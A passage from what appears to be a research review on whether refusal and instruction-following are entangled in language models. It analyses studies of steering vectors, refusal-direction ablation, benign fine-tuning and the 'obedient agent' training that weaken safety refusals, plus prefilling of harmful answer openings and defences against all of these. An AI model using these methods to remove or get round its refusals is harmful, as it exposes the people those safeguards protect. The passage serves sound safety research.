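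In this model, part of the refusal is in the text it has already generated, which becomes input for the rest of its output. An edit that fully removes refusal must therefore also change the chain of thought. That could affect mathematics too, especially when the direction is computed from the chain of thought. Chains that end in refusal probably contain more weighing of consequences and more reconsideration than chains that end in compliance, and a difference in means would capture these patterns along with the refusal. Removing them could make a model less likely to check its work.

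The three benchmarks don't test constraints on format, length or content, so the losses are evidence only of damage to reasoning. A model that solves fewer AIME problems may still keep to a word limit. IFEval scores for the same ablated models would show whether it does.

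## Does steering a model to follow instructions weaken its refusals?

Researchers can change refusal by ablating the refusal direction, then look for side effects on other behaviours. They can also run the experiment in reverse, steering a model towards following an instruction and counting its refusals. If refusal and instruction-following are entangled in the model's activations, a steering vector for a harmless instruction such as "answer in JSON" could also affect refusals.

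### How to build an instruction vector

Stolfo and colleagues built such vectors for Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B and two Gemma 2 models. Over N requests with the instruction (x⁺) and without it (x), the average difference in activations at the last token of the prompt is

v = (1/N) Σ [ h(x⁺) − h(x) ]

Scaling v to length 1 gives a direction u. While the model processes a new request, they add cu to the activation at one layer and at every token. For format instructions,

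c = z − h · u

where z is the average reading along u on prompts that contain the instruction. If that average is 8 and the current reading is 3, for example, c is 5. An activation that already reads 8 stays as it is.

The steering vectors are quite specific. In Phi-3, the JSON vector mainly promotes tokens such as "[{" and "JSON". A vector for avoiding a word made that word more likely, so Stolfo and colleagues instead subtracted the vector for including it.

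Without a written instruction, steering raised the share of format constraints the models met from about 10% to about 30%. With the instruction in the prompt, the models already met between 60% and 90% of the constraints, and steering clearly helped only two of the four models. Adding a brevity vector at increasing strengths shortened one of Phi-3's film plots from 324 words to 23. Steering usually lowered answer quality slightly, but a few steered answers were repetitive or nonsensical.

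### JSON steering and harmful requests

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tested how the same method affects safety. They built JSON vectors for three chat models from 400 harmless prompts and used 100 others to check whether the output was valid JSON. They then sent the steered models 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and used its classifier to identify harmful answers.

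They also built a "compliance" vector. They paired each of 100 harmless requests with the start of a refusal and with the start of a helpful answer, then found the main direction in the model's activations that separates the refusals from the helpful answers. The table shows the results for both vectors, in percent.

| Model | Valid JSON, before and after JSON steering | Harmful compliance, no steering | Harmful compliance, JSON steering | Harmful compliance, compliance steering |
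|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61 → 74 | 0 | 11.5 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 63 → 69 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 38.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 69 → 81 | 3.25 | 15.5 | 25.5 |

Compliance steering has the larger effect, but it isn't a test of entanglement, because the compliance vector is the refusal vector reversed:

v(compliance) = −v(refusal)

Adding it therefore subtracts refusal. The rise from 2% to 38.5% in Llama 3 shows that a refusal vector calculated only from harmless requests also controls refusals of harmful ones, but not that following instructions weakens refusals.

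Xiong and colleagues also tried a mixed vector, built from harmless requests paired with helpful answers and harmful requests paired with refusals. In one comparison on Llama 3, harmful compliance was 5% with this vector and 36% with the ordinary compliance vector. But refusals of harmless requests fell only from 2% to 1%, a difference of one prompt in 100, so the mixed vector may have had very little effect.

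The JSON result shows that refusal and instruction-following are entangled in behaviour, because the steering vector comes from a formatting instruction unrelated to safety. The result measures instruction-following directly, but for only one format.

However, Llama 3 had the smallest gain in valid JSON (6 prompts out of 100, which could easily be chance) and the largest rise in harmful compliance (18 points). If better instruction-following were itself weakening refusals, Llama 3's refusals should not have weakened the most. Three models are too few to settle this, but the pattern suggests that the vector may disturb refusals in some other way.

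The effect also looks smaller on another benchmark, SORRY-Bench. Xiong and colleagues used two judges to count refusals of its harmful requests. JSON steering lowered the refusal rate by 10 percentage points in Llama 2, 2 in Llama 3 and 15 in Gemma when measured with a small refusal classifier, but by 4, 3 and 5 points when measured with SORRY-Bench's own evaluator. Even without steering, Llama 3's refusal rate was 25% with the classifier and 86% with the evaluator. The evaluator did detect a large effect from compliance steering, which cut Llama 3's refusals from 86% to 30%. JSON steering probably does weaken refusals, but the amount depends heavily on the requests and the judge.

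### Changed first words or a lower harm score

Xiong and colleagues suggest that steering may weaken refusals by changing the first few words of the answer. Under the shallow safety alignment hypothesis, safety training mainly affects those words. A vector that makes an opening bracket more likely makes "I cannot" less likely, and the model then continues the answer it has begun.

KL divergence measures how much the steered and original models' next-token probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. Measured at each token of 125 harmful answers written by another model, Mistral 7B, the divergence was largest at the first few tokens and then quickly levelled off.

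A peak at the start fits the explanation, but it would fit many others. KL divergence measures only how much the probabilities changed, so it can't show whether they moved away from refusal. Once a harmful answer is under way, both models are continuing the same text and tend to assign similar probabilities to what comes next. Almost any edit that made a model less likely to refuse would therefore produce a peak at the start.

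If steering reduces refusals only by changing the first words of the answer, then refusal and instruction-following conflict only at the start of the answer, as they do when a question demands a one-letter answer. JSON is less restrictive than a single letter, since a model can put a refusal inside a JSON object. The explanation could be tested by applying the steering vector only after the tenth token of the answer. If it is right, most of the refusals should return.

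Xiong and colleagues also suggest that steering makes harmful requests look harmless to the model. Suppose the model refuses whenever a harm score w · h is above a threshold. Adding αv to the activation changes the score to

w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

Suppose, as an invented example, that the score is 3, the refusal threshold is 1 and the steering strength α is 10. If the inner product w · v is −0.25, the score falls by 2.5 to 0.5, and the model complies. If v is orthogonal to w, the score stays at 3 and the model refuses. The strength matters as much as the overlap, since halving α to 5 with w · v still at −0.25 would leave the score at 1.75, above the threshold. Requests with scores closer to the threshold need a smaller drop to fall below it, so a vector can remove some refusals and leave others in place.

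Xiong and colleagues plotted Llama 3's activations at layer 30 using t-SNE, a method that shows high-dimensional points in two dimensions while keeping near neighbours close together. They drew a straight line between the harmful and harmless requests. After JSON steering, 58.2% of the harmful requests fell on the harmless side, and after compliance steering, 60.8% did.

A line on a t-SNE plot is weak evidence about the model. t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods but distorts distances and directions, so a straight line on the plot doesn't correspond to a threshold on w · h. The positions also depend on the settings and on which other points are plotted. Xiong and colleagues call the line only an illustrative diagnostic. The percentages don't track behaviour well either. They are nearly equal for the two vectors, but compliance steering caused about twice as much harmful compliance.

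Layer 30 is also near the end of a 32-layer model, so the shift could mean only that the model is about to write a bracket instead of an apology. A more direct test would be to train a linear probe for harm on the full activations and calculate the inner product of the probe's direction with the JSON vector.

### Does overlap with the refusal direction predict the damage?

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six chat models towards or away from traits such as self-awareness, openness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They used cosine similarity to measure each steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction, and also measured how quickly harmful compliance changed with steering strength.

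In five of the six models, the cosine explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in their effect on harmful compliance. Steering increased harmful compliance when the vector pointed away from refusal and reduced it when the vector pointed towards refusal. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, showed no such relationship. These figures come from harmful requests with a simple jailbreak added. Without the jailbreak, steering typically changed harmful compliance by less than 15 points.

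This supports the inner-product account, but another experiment by Li and colleagues is evidence against its simplest version. In the invented example, removing the part of v along w would keep the score at 3 and preserve the refusal. When Li and colleagues removed the part of each steering vector along the refusal direction, the vector's effect on harmful compliance shrank by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models. They suggest that the vectors also overlap with other refusal directions, or that later layers turn an orthogonal vector into one that affects refusal. The cosine may therefore predict well how much a vector weakens refusal without accounting for most of that effect.

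Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, searched for a better direction to remove from steering vectors. Their method adjusts a direction until the steered model refuses harmful requests at least as readily as the original, while limiting changes to the intended trait and to refusals of harmless requests. In Qwen2.5 7B, steering raised average compliance with harmful requests from 24.5% to 35.0% across seven sets of prompts, six of them with jailbreaks. Removing the standard refusal direction from the vectors lowered compliance only to 33.6%, while removing the learned direction lowered it to 15.7% and kept the vectors' full effect on the traits.

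So a vector can keep its intended effect without weakening refusals, at least for these traits. It is less clear from the experiment why the original vectors weakened them. With the learned direction removed from the vectors, the model refused more than it did without any steering, so the edited vectors must actively promote refusal. The search may therefore have found a useful new vector without identifying the part of the old one that weakened refusals.

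In their main experiments, Li and Kasneci steered models towards corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. Applying their method to a vector that steers models to write JSON would be a good test of whether refusal and instruction-following are entangled in activations. If the share of valid JSON outputs stayed high while refusals recovered, following that format would not depend on the part of the vector that weakens refusals.

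### Would any vector do the same?

Steering experiments need random-vector controls as much as ablation experiments do, because a large enough vector might weaken refusals regardless of what it represents. Xiong and colleagues report no such control for their JSON result, although they cite a 2025 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which even random directions broke safety behaviour.

Random vectors can also appear to improve instruction-following. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B contradictory instructions. In one test, the user asked for the capital of China in at least 30 words, while the system prompt asked for fewer than 5. Zeng added a vector intended to make the model favour the system prompt. At high strengths the answers became shorter, but a random vector of the same magnitude also shortened them. Zeng concluded that even random steering can increase instruction-following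 when it is strong enough.

This conclusion comes from a few case studies, and some of the apparent obedience is degraded output. At strength 10, Zeng's own vector produced the answer "I is a fascinating city known at the West." In another test, the system prompt told the model to use the word "like" fewer than two times, while the user asked for it at least ten times. The steered model repeated a phrase containing the word until it had used it 339 times. A checking program like IFEval's would count that answer as following the user's instruction.

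Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, ran a larger comparison using a different kind of steering, which increases a model's attention to the instruction's tokens. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's average IFEval accuracy from 77.5% to 81.8%. Amplifying randomly chosen prompt tokens raised it to 79.2%, about 40% of the full gain. The random result varied by about a percentage point between runs, so the exact share is uncertain, but part of the improvement apparently didn't depend on targeting the instruction.

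Kang and Kim also report that PASTA, an older attention-steering method, raised format accuracy from 79.2% to 98.9% on school mathematics problems with a required answer format, but lowered the share of correct answers from 82.7% to 62.7%. If a model steered this way also refused less, general damage to the model would be as likely a cause as any link between instruction-following and refusal.

Researchers would need to repeat the JSON experiment with random vectors that move the activations equally far at the same layer and tokens before inferring overlap from its result. In the invented example, if w and v both have length 1, the inner product of w and a random v in Llama 3 8B typically has a magnitude of only about 0.016, so steering at strength 10 would move the harm score from 3 to perhaps 2.84. If random vectors still raised Llama 3's harmful compliance from 2% to around 20%, overlap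 with a harm or refusal direction would be a poor explanation, and the JSON result would provide little evidence about instructions.

If random vectors left harmful compliance near 2%, something specific to the JSON vector would be responsible for the increase, but the cause could still be either overlap with refusal or competition for the first words of the response. Testing the instruction in the prompt without steering would also help, because neutral written instructions can reduce refusals and the vector may only reproduce that effect.

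### The cost of steering towards refusal

Steering a model towards refusal makes it worse at harmless tasks, as expected if refusal and instruction-following conflict, but much of the decline is simply extra refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that stronger steering increases refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, for every direction tested. *PatchBench* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for a refusal vector built in the same way as Xiong and colleagues' compliance vector but with the opposite sign.

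*OPIUM* (2026) reports that a standard refusal vector lowered Qwen2.5 7B's harmful compliance from 32.5% to 14.1%, but also lowered the share of prompts it answered fully in an over-refusal test from 56.3% to 38.4%. An optimised vector raised that share to 61.3%, but harmful compliance rose to 27.5%. In Llama 3.1 8B, optimising the vector raised the share of full answers by only two percentage points. Better vectors can therefore reduce the trade-off, but they did not remove it in these two models.

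Getting the last part of the safety gain can make a model refuse many more harmless prompts. Li and Kasneci tested their method on Llama 3.1 8B without its limits on false refusals and on changes to the trait. Harmful compliance was 0.7 points below the unsteered model's, compared with 1.6 points above it with both limits. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by 50 points.

The evidence on whether steering harms other abilities is mixed. In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), refusal steering and several related interventions raised over-refusal by 10 to 18 points but barely changed MMLU or GSM8K scores. The paper's own learned interventions lowered scores in programming and in calling software tools, both of which require exact output formats.

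*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports broader damage from strengthening a single refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini. Accuracy fell in every category of MMLU, including those with no sensitive content, and a search found no refusals among the benchmark answers. The steered model chose option C far more often than any other. This bias suggests that steering disrupted the model generally rather than making it more cautious. The small losses in *Constitutional adapters* suggest that raising refusals doesn't always cause such disruption.

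None of these results shows whether a model steered towards refusal still follows constraints in the prompts it answers. An IFEval score alone would not show this either, because refusals also lower it. Suppose a model meets every constraint in 80 of 100 harmless prompts, and steering makes it refuse 15 of the 100 at random. If it still succeeds on 80% of the other 85, it will succeed on about 68, and its score will fall by 12 points. Researchers would need to report the refusal rate and the score on answered prompts separately.

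### Does a less sycophantic model refuse more?

If a model complies with harmful requests because it is sycophantic, making it less sycophantic should make it refuse more often. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) tested this idea on three Qwen3.5 base models. Sycophancy differs from instruction-following, since a model can flatter a user and still ignore a word limit, but both involve giving users what they ask for.

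Wang, Zou and Wu found a sparse-autoencoder feature associated with sycophancy and steered each model with it during fine-tuning, adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model trained on a mixture of sycophantic answers and ordinary Alpaca examples. Because the vector already supplied some of the sycophancy, the weights had less of it to learn. They then tested the model without the vector.

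In the largest model, with 35 billion parameters, this cut sycophantic answers from 345 to 131 out of 400, compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Refusals of harmful requests rose only from 237 to 242 out of 296. In the 2-billion-parameter model, sycophancy fell by 43 points and refusals by 7. Adding the feature with the opposite sign made all three models more sycophantic but hardly changed their refusals.

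Random directions, used as a control, sometimes raised refusals at least as much as the sycophancy feature did, so even the small gain in the largest model may have had nothing to do with sycophancy. The strength of the vector also mattered a great deal. In the smallest model, the weaker vector lowered refusals, but in a run at twice that strength the model refused 75.7% of the harmful requests, compared with 41.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

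Reducing sycophancy seemed to help preserve refusals when the user applied pressure. Wang and colleagues added a sentence or two of praise, trust or disappointment to each harmful request, along with an instruction to answer directly. After ordinary fine-tuning on sycophantic answers, the largest model refused 190 of the 296 requests, down from 272. After training with a stronger sycophancy vector, it refused 268.

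This is behavioural evidence that learning to please users can weaken refusals when a prompt appeals to that tendency. But every added text combined an emotional appeal with an instruction to answer directly or not to refuse. The less sycophantic models may have been less affected by the appeal, the instruction or both. Testing the instruction alone would help show which.

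## Why does training on harmless instructions weaken refusals?

Training a model on sycophantic answers predictably makes it give in more easily to pressure, but training on harmless data without flattery can also weaken its refusals. If this training makes the model more obedient, better instruction-following comes at the expense of refusal, and the two are entangled in behaviour. But the training may only disturb a fragile refusal mechanism, in which case the loss of refusals may have little to do with instruction-following.

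### Harmless data and an "obedient agent"

Qi, Zeng and colleagues were the first to report the effect, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B for one epoch on public datasets with no harmful content, then sent the models 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored each answer for harm from 1 to 5, and the table gives the percentage that scored 5.

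| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama 2 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not tested | 0 → 18.8 |

The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own system prompt. Llama 2 lost more refusals when the researchers raised the learning rate or reduced the batch size.

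Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes but tested neither. The model might forget its safety training, as neural networks often forget old tasks when they learn new ones. Or helpfulness and harmlessness might conflict, so that training on helpful answers makes the model less likely to refuse.

Another of their experiments shows that the second cause is at least possible. They wrote ten examples in which the model called itself an "absolutely obedient agent" and carried out harmless requests, such as writing something funny about cats. After training on these, GPT-3.5 Turbo responded to up to 87.3% of the harmful requests with answers that scored 5, and Llama 2 to up to 72.1%. The system prompt in the test also addressed the model as the obedient agent, but the original models gave no such answers with the same prompt. So a model can learn obedience from harmless examples and, as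 a result, stop refusing many harmful requests. The Alpaca examples don't tell the model to be obedient, though, and training on them may weaken refusals in some other way.

### What a probe from the original model can still read

If fine-tuning erased a model's safety training, the model might no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues tested this on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using 1,600 training examples per run. They trained seven models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets with LoRA and three random seeds, which produced 105 versions. Another 15 came from a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token, and 18 came from full fine-tuning of two of the seven models.

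Cao and colleagues call Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca (a set of programming instructions) instruction-style datasets, which contain varied requests. GSM8K (maths problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions) are task-style datasets, which each contain one kind of problem. The researchers counted refusal as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points. In the seven main models, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. Training on GSM8K or MedQA mostly changed compliance by only a few points. The exception was OLMo 2 13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after training on GSM8K.

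One of the test requests is for instructions on robbing a bank. The original Llama 3.1 8B refuses, and so does a version trained on GSM8K, but a version trained on Alpaca starts to answer.

To find out what had changed inside the models, Cao and colleagues trained probes on each original model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They did this at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template. They then froze the probes and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. A newly trained probe could have found information about harm wherever fine-tuning had moved it, whereas a frozen probe works only if the information keeps its original form. They measured how far apart the probe's scores were:

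d′ = (mean score of harmful requests − mean score of harmless requests) / standard deviation of the scores

Dividing a fine-tuned model's d′ by the original model's gives the share of the separation that remains after fine-tuning. For example, if the two groups were 6 standard deviations apart before fine-tuning and 3 afterwards, 50% remains.

In all 138 versions, the separation at the last token of the request was between 97% and 113% of the original. That includes a version of Ministral 8B that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests.

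At the last token of the template, the versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 38%, compared with 87% for the others. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while harmless ones had stayed where they were. With the original model's threshold, the probe missed a median of 39% of the harmful requests at this token, but at most 3% at the end of the request.

The bank-robbery request shows the shift on a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. At the end of the template, the request scored 1.02 in the original Llama, 1.01 after fine-tuning on GSM8K and 0.52 after fine-tuning on Alpaca. At the end of the request, the probe still classified it as harmful in both fine-tuned versions.

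Across the 138 versions, the more harmful compliance had risen, the less separation remained at the end of the template, with a Spearman correlation of −0.87 (−1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed). The pattern also held within a single model, where the harmful requests it complied with had a median score of 0.39 at the end of the template, compared with 0.62 for those it still refused. The original model's scores barely predicted which requests a fine-tuned version would comply with, so fine-tuning did not simply make the model comply with requests that were already borderline.

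Other work has linked the end of the request to recognizing harm and the end of the template to refusing, so these models probably still recognize harm but are less inclined to refuse. A test on harmless prompts written to look harmful, which chat models often refuse, also supports this. The original models' probes wrongly flagged 47% to 83% of these prompts as harmful at the end of the template, but only 1% to 6% at the end of the request.

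### How far the probe results go

Cao and colleagues ran several checks. The table gives the median share of the original separation that remained.

| What the probe reads | Position | Refusal weakened | Refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | End of request | 103% | 101% |
| Harm | End of template | 38% | 87% |
| Harm, with a retrained probe | End of template | 67% | 95% |
| Harm, in requests from other sources | End of request | 84% | 94% |
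| Harm, in requests from other sources | End of template | 46% | 89% |
| Length of the request | End of template | 58% | 72% |

Retraining the probe recovered some of the lost separation, so fine-tuning had partly rearranged and partly removed the information at the end of the template. Information about request length also faded there, so fine-tuning disturbs this position in general. But the harm reading tracked refusal much more closely. In all eight models, every version with weakened refusal kept less of the harm reading than every version whose refusal had not weakened, while the length reading showed this pattern in only two models.

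The near-perfect preservation at the end of the request depends partly on the test data. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so a probe could tell them apart by style as well as harm. On requests from other sources, the probes were less accurate even in the original models, and the models with weakened refusal kept 84% of the separation, still far more than at the end of the template.

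Some link between the end of the template and refusal is unavoidable, because the model computes the first word of its answer there, and making that word less likely to be a refusal must change the activations by the final layers. The timing of the changes is more informative. In runs that ended with weakened refusal, the separation had fallen to a median of 50% after 25 of the 200 training steps, while harmful compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points. This would make sense if a model complies only once the score has fallen past some threshold. But the score alone doesn't predict whether a model will comply. After training on Alpaca, Llama still declined a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria, although the score had dropped from 0.97 to 0.30.

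The results rule out the possibility that the model forgot the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, but it may have forgotten how to respond to harmful ones. Cao and colleagues did not change the activations to see whether refusals came back. They also didn't measure instruction-following, so their experiment can't show whether the models that refused less often had become more likely to follow instructions.

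### Safety in the first few words

A model could keep recognising harm and still lose its refusals if these depend on the first few words of its answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue for this idea, called the shallow safety alignment hypothesis, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They wrote the first words of an answer for the model and let it continue. The base version of Llama 2 7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of their harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when its answers had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The chat version normally refuses nearly all such requests, but it gave harmful answers to 42.1% of them when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

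Harmless training data can also change the first words of a model's responses. Chat models learn to open with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in many datasets begin directly with the content. The model assigns these unfamiliar openings a low probability, so their loss (−log P) is high. A token with a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, compared with about 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9. The first few tokens therefore cause large updates, which Qi and colleagues suggest also disturb refusal openings such as "I cannot".

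The speed of the damage fits this account. Fine-tuning the chat version on summaries of conversations raised its harmful compliance from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first 10 steps, but only to 25.5% after more than 600. Training on database queries raised it to 13.6% in 10 steps and 14.9% by the end. The account would also explain why Fraser and colleagues saw much less damage when they trained Llama 1B on its own answers, since those already begin the way the model usually begins.

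As a test, Qi and colleagues restricted how much fine-tuning could change the first five tokens. Their method multiplies each token's update by

w = 2σ( −β log [π / π₀] )

where π is the token's current probability, π₀ is its probability in the original chat model, and β sets how strict the limit is. At the start of training, π equals π₀ and w is 1, as in ordinary fine-tuning. Suppose the probability of a training token has risen from 0.01 to 0.5. With β = 2, the value they used for the second to fifth tokens, w has fallen to about 0.0008, so training has almost stopped raising that probability. With β = 0.1, the value for all tokens after the fifth, w is still about 0.8.

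The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B, whose harmful compliance was 1.5% before training. The task score is accuracy for GSM8K and similarity to the reference answer for the other two tasks.

| Training data | Harmful compliance, ordinary → restricted | Task score, ordinary → restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation summaries | 23.4% → 3.2% | 51.7 → 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% → 3.2% | 99.1 → 98.5 |
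| GSM8K | 3.3% → 2.0% | 41.7 → 37.4 |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% → 4.6% | not applicable |

The model learned the first two tasks almost as well as with ordinary fine-tuning and kept most of its refusals. The choice of which tokens to restrict matters, because a loose limit on every token did not protect refusals and a strict one prevented the model from learning the tasks.

This is strong evidence that the weakening of refusals comes through the first few tokens of the response, and that a model can learn a harmless task without it. It is weaker evidence against obedience as the cause, because obedience would also affect the first few tokens, and the restriction would suppress that effect too.

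Training can protect the later words of an answer too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged version of DPO that suppresses unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO at positions 20 to 100 of the answer. Information about harm also remains in the model's activations once an answer is under way. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when researchers insert the template tokens for the start of the assistant's turn partway through a harmful answer, harm is easy to read from the activations at those tokens, and becomes easier to read as the answer gets longer.

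### Instruction-style and task-style data

The contrast between Alpaca and GSM8K suggests that learning to follow varied instructions weakens refusals, while learning a narrow skill does not. Earlier work had also linked weaker refusals to instruction-style data. But summarising conversations and writing database queries are narrow tasks too, and training on each weakened Llama 2's refusals.

The results for GSM8K also conflict. Cao and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B complied with only 0.3% of harmful requests after LoRA training on GSM8K, whereas *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that the same kind of training made the same model substantially less safe.

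Training on Alpaca does not always weaken refusals much either. *Safety Offset Learning* reports results for Llama 3.1 8B models trained on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. Their average harm score on AdvBench was 1.13 on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5, up from 1.01 before training, so at most 13% of the answers scored above 1. Cao and colleagues also trained the same model on Alpaca, and their versions complied with 34% to 59% of a mixture of AdvBench and HarmBench requests. The cleaning, the number of examples, the LoRA settings and the test requests could all have contributed to the difference.

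Instruction-style data often do more damage, perhaps partly because their requests are phrased like harmful ones. Alpaca and the sets of harmful requests both contain many short commands such as "Explain..." and "Provide...", so a new way of answering harmless commands could easily spread to harmful ones. Maths problems look quite different, so a model can change how it answers them without changing its other behaviour. If so, refusals weaken because harmless and harmful prompts look alike, not because the model has become better at following instructions. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

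### Conflicting gradients and general drift

Some researchers blame particular examples in the training data. A training step changes the weights by −ηg, where g is the gradient of the loss on the harmless example and η is the learning rate. If g_R is the gradient of the loss on refusals of harmful requests, the step changes that loss by about

−η (g_R · g)

When the loss gradients for a harmless example and for refusals have a negative dot product, training on that example raises the loss on refusals and makes refusals less likely. A dataset without such examples should then be safe to train on.

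In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled those from harmful training data and selected the 100 least similar as "low-conflict" examples. Full fine-tuning on these raised Llama 3.1 8B's harmful compliance from 6.2% to 52.7%, while 100 random examples raised it to 76.2%. Low-conflict examples chosen by a second ranking method raised it to 66.7%. In a version of the model with extra safety training, harmful compliance reached 70.6% with the second method's low-conflict examples and 63.4% with random ones.

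Conflict therefore affects how much the training weakens refusals, at least with the first ranking, but avoiding the examples that conflict most does not prevent the damage. The ranking is only relative, so even the lowest-ranked examples in Alpaca may conflict somewhat with refusals. The gradients also change during training, so an example that conflicts little at the start may conflict more later.

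General damage to the model is a larger problem for interpreting these experiments. Full fine-tuning on 100 random examples lowered Llama's MMLU score from 68.6 to 55.0, and 5,000 examples lowered it to 28.0, close to the 25 expected from guessing. The result is cleaner for Qwen2.5 7B, whose harmful compliance rose from 7.3% to 63.6% after 100 examples while its MMLU score fell only from 74.3 to 69.7. LoRA changed Llama much less. It left harmful compliance at 2.4% after 100 examples, and after 5,000 it raised compliance to 44.8% while lowering the MMLU score by about three points. So refusals can weaken a great deal without a comparable loss of knowledge. Guo and colleagues did not test whether the models still followed constraints on format or length.

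They conclude that fine-tuning disrupts the last steps between recognising harm and refusing. In the fine-tuned Llama, words that begin a refusal still became more likely in the later layers, but words that begin a helpful answer became even more likely. Copying the final layer's activation from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This copying experiment adds little support for their conclusion, because the final activation largely determines the next word in any model.

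Guo and colleagues also made the fine-tuned models start their answers with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", which cut compliance with harmful requests from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of Llama and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. They take this as a sign that the models' safety representations survived. But in the experiments with Llama 2, a refusal phrase worked just as well on base models that never had safety training. The drop in compliance may only mean that text beginning with an apology usually continues as a refusal.

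Even low-conflict examples may weaken refusals because they move a model's weights in the same direction as harmful examples do. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model on harmful examples and recorded how its weights changed. When they trained Qwen3 8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly, its weights moved steadily in the same direction as the harmful copy's. Its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the weights were moving fastest, then dropped below 1 as they slowed. This fits the idea that a model can drift somewhat before it quickly loses its refusals.

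The shared direction may come from the training method rather than from harm. Both runs taught a model to imitate written answers, which could change the weights in similar ways whatever the answers contain. *Safety Offset Learning* supports this objection. Early in training on ordinary Alpaca examples, the changes to some of Llama's weights had a cosine similarity of 0.29 with the changes from one set of harmful data. Yet a longer run on the same kind of examples left the model's harm score at 1.00.

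Fine-tuning can also change a model considerably at the point where refusals form without weakening those refusals. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the activations at the end of the template moved by a median of 84% of the distance between the averages for harmful and harmless instructions, even in versions that kept their refusals.

### Learning to stop refusing

*Safety Offset Learning* proposes that the weakening of refusals depends on the change in behaviour that each example requires. If the training data answer a harmless prompt that the model would have refused, they train it to switch from refusing to complying, as harmful training data do. The model may then make the same switch on requests that it should refuse.

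The researchers found that this lesson spread to harmful requests only when the original model refused a large share of the training prompts and the prompts did not share an obvious surface pattern that let the model treat them as a special case. In one comparison, the original Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of one set of harmless prompts and 91% of another. After training on helpful answers to the first set, which had such a pattern, the model failed to refuse 5% of the harmful requests, compared with 69% after training on the second set, which had no such pattern.

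They also built four versions of a dataset with the same answers but differently worded prompts. The original model refused 6% of the prompts in one version and 88% in another, and training on these versions led to average harm scores of 1.07 and 2.03 respectively. The other two versions fell in between on both measures. Each result comes from a single training run, but the differences are large, and the content of the answers can't explain them because the answers were identical.

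This is good behavioural evidence that a model can learn compliance from harmless data and extend it to harmful requests. Refusals of ordinary instructions did not fall. A model trained on the researchers' main dataset refused 3.5% of 200 such instructions, compared with 3.0% before training. This doesn't settle whether the model became more obedient in other ways, because it rarely refused ordinary instructions to begin with and the researchers did not test whether it met constraints.

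Learning to comply with requests it would have refused probably explains only part of why ordinary datasets weaken a model's refusals. Llama refused only 2% of a set of 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had selected for their resemblance to harmful data, so training on them rarely required it to switch from refusing to complying. The training still raised its harm score on AdvBench to 1.59, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary cleaned Alpaca.

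### Obedience or disturbance?

When training on ordinary datasets weakens refusals, the evidence favours the explanation that it disrupts the refusal mechanism over the explanation that it teaches the model to obey. The models in these experiments already followed instructions well and refused few harmless requests, so training on Alpaca could do little to make them more obedient. Training Llama 2 on conversation summaries did most of its damage to refusals within 10 steps, and limiting changes to the first five tokens of the model's answers prevented most of that damage. If training on answers to harmless requests were enough to teach obedience, training Llama 1B on answers it wrote itself should also have done so in Fraser and colleagues' experiments.

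Training can still teach obedience deliberately. The ten "obedient agent" examples taught it explicitly, and *Safety Offset Learning* used prompts that rewarded the model for answering where it would have refused. Both target the choice between refusing and complying, which is only a small part of instruction-following, so a model can learn to comply with every request without getting better at, for example, keeping to a word limit.

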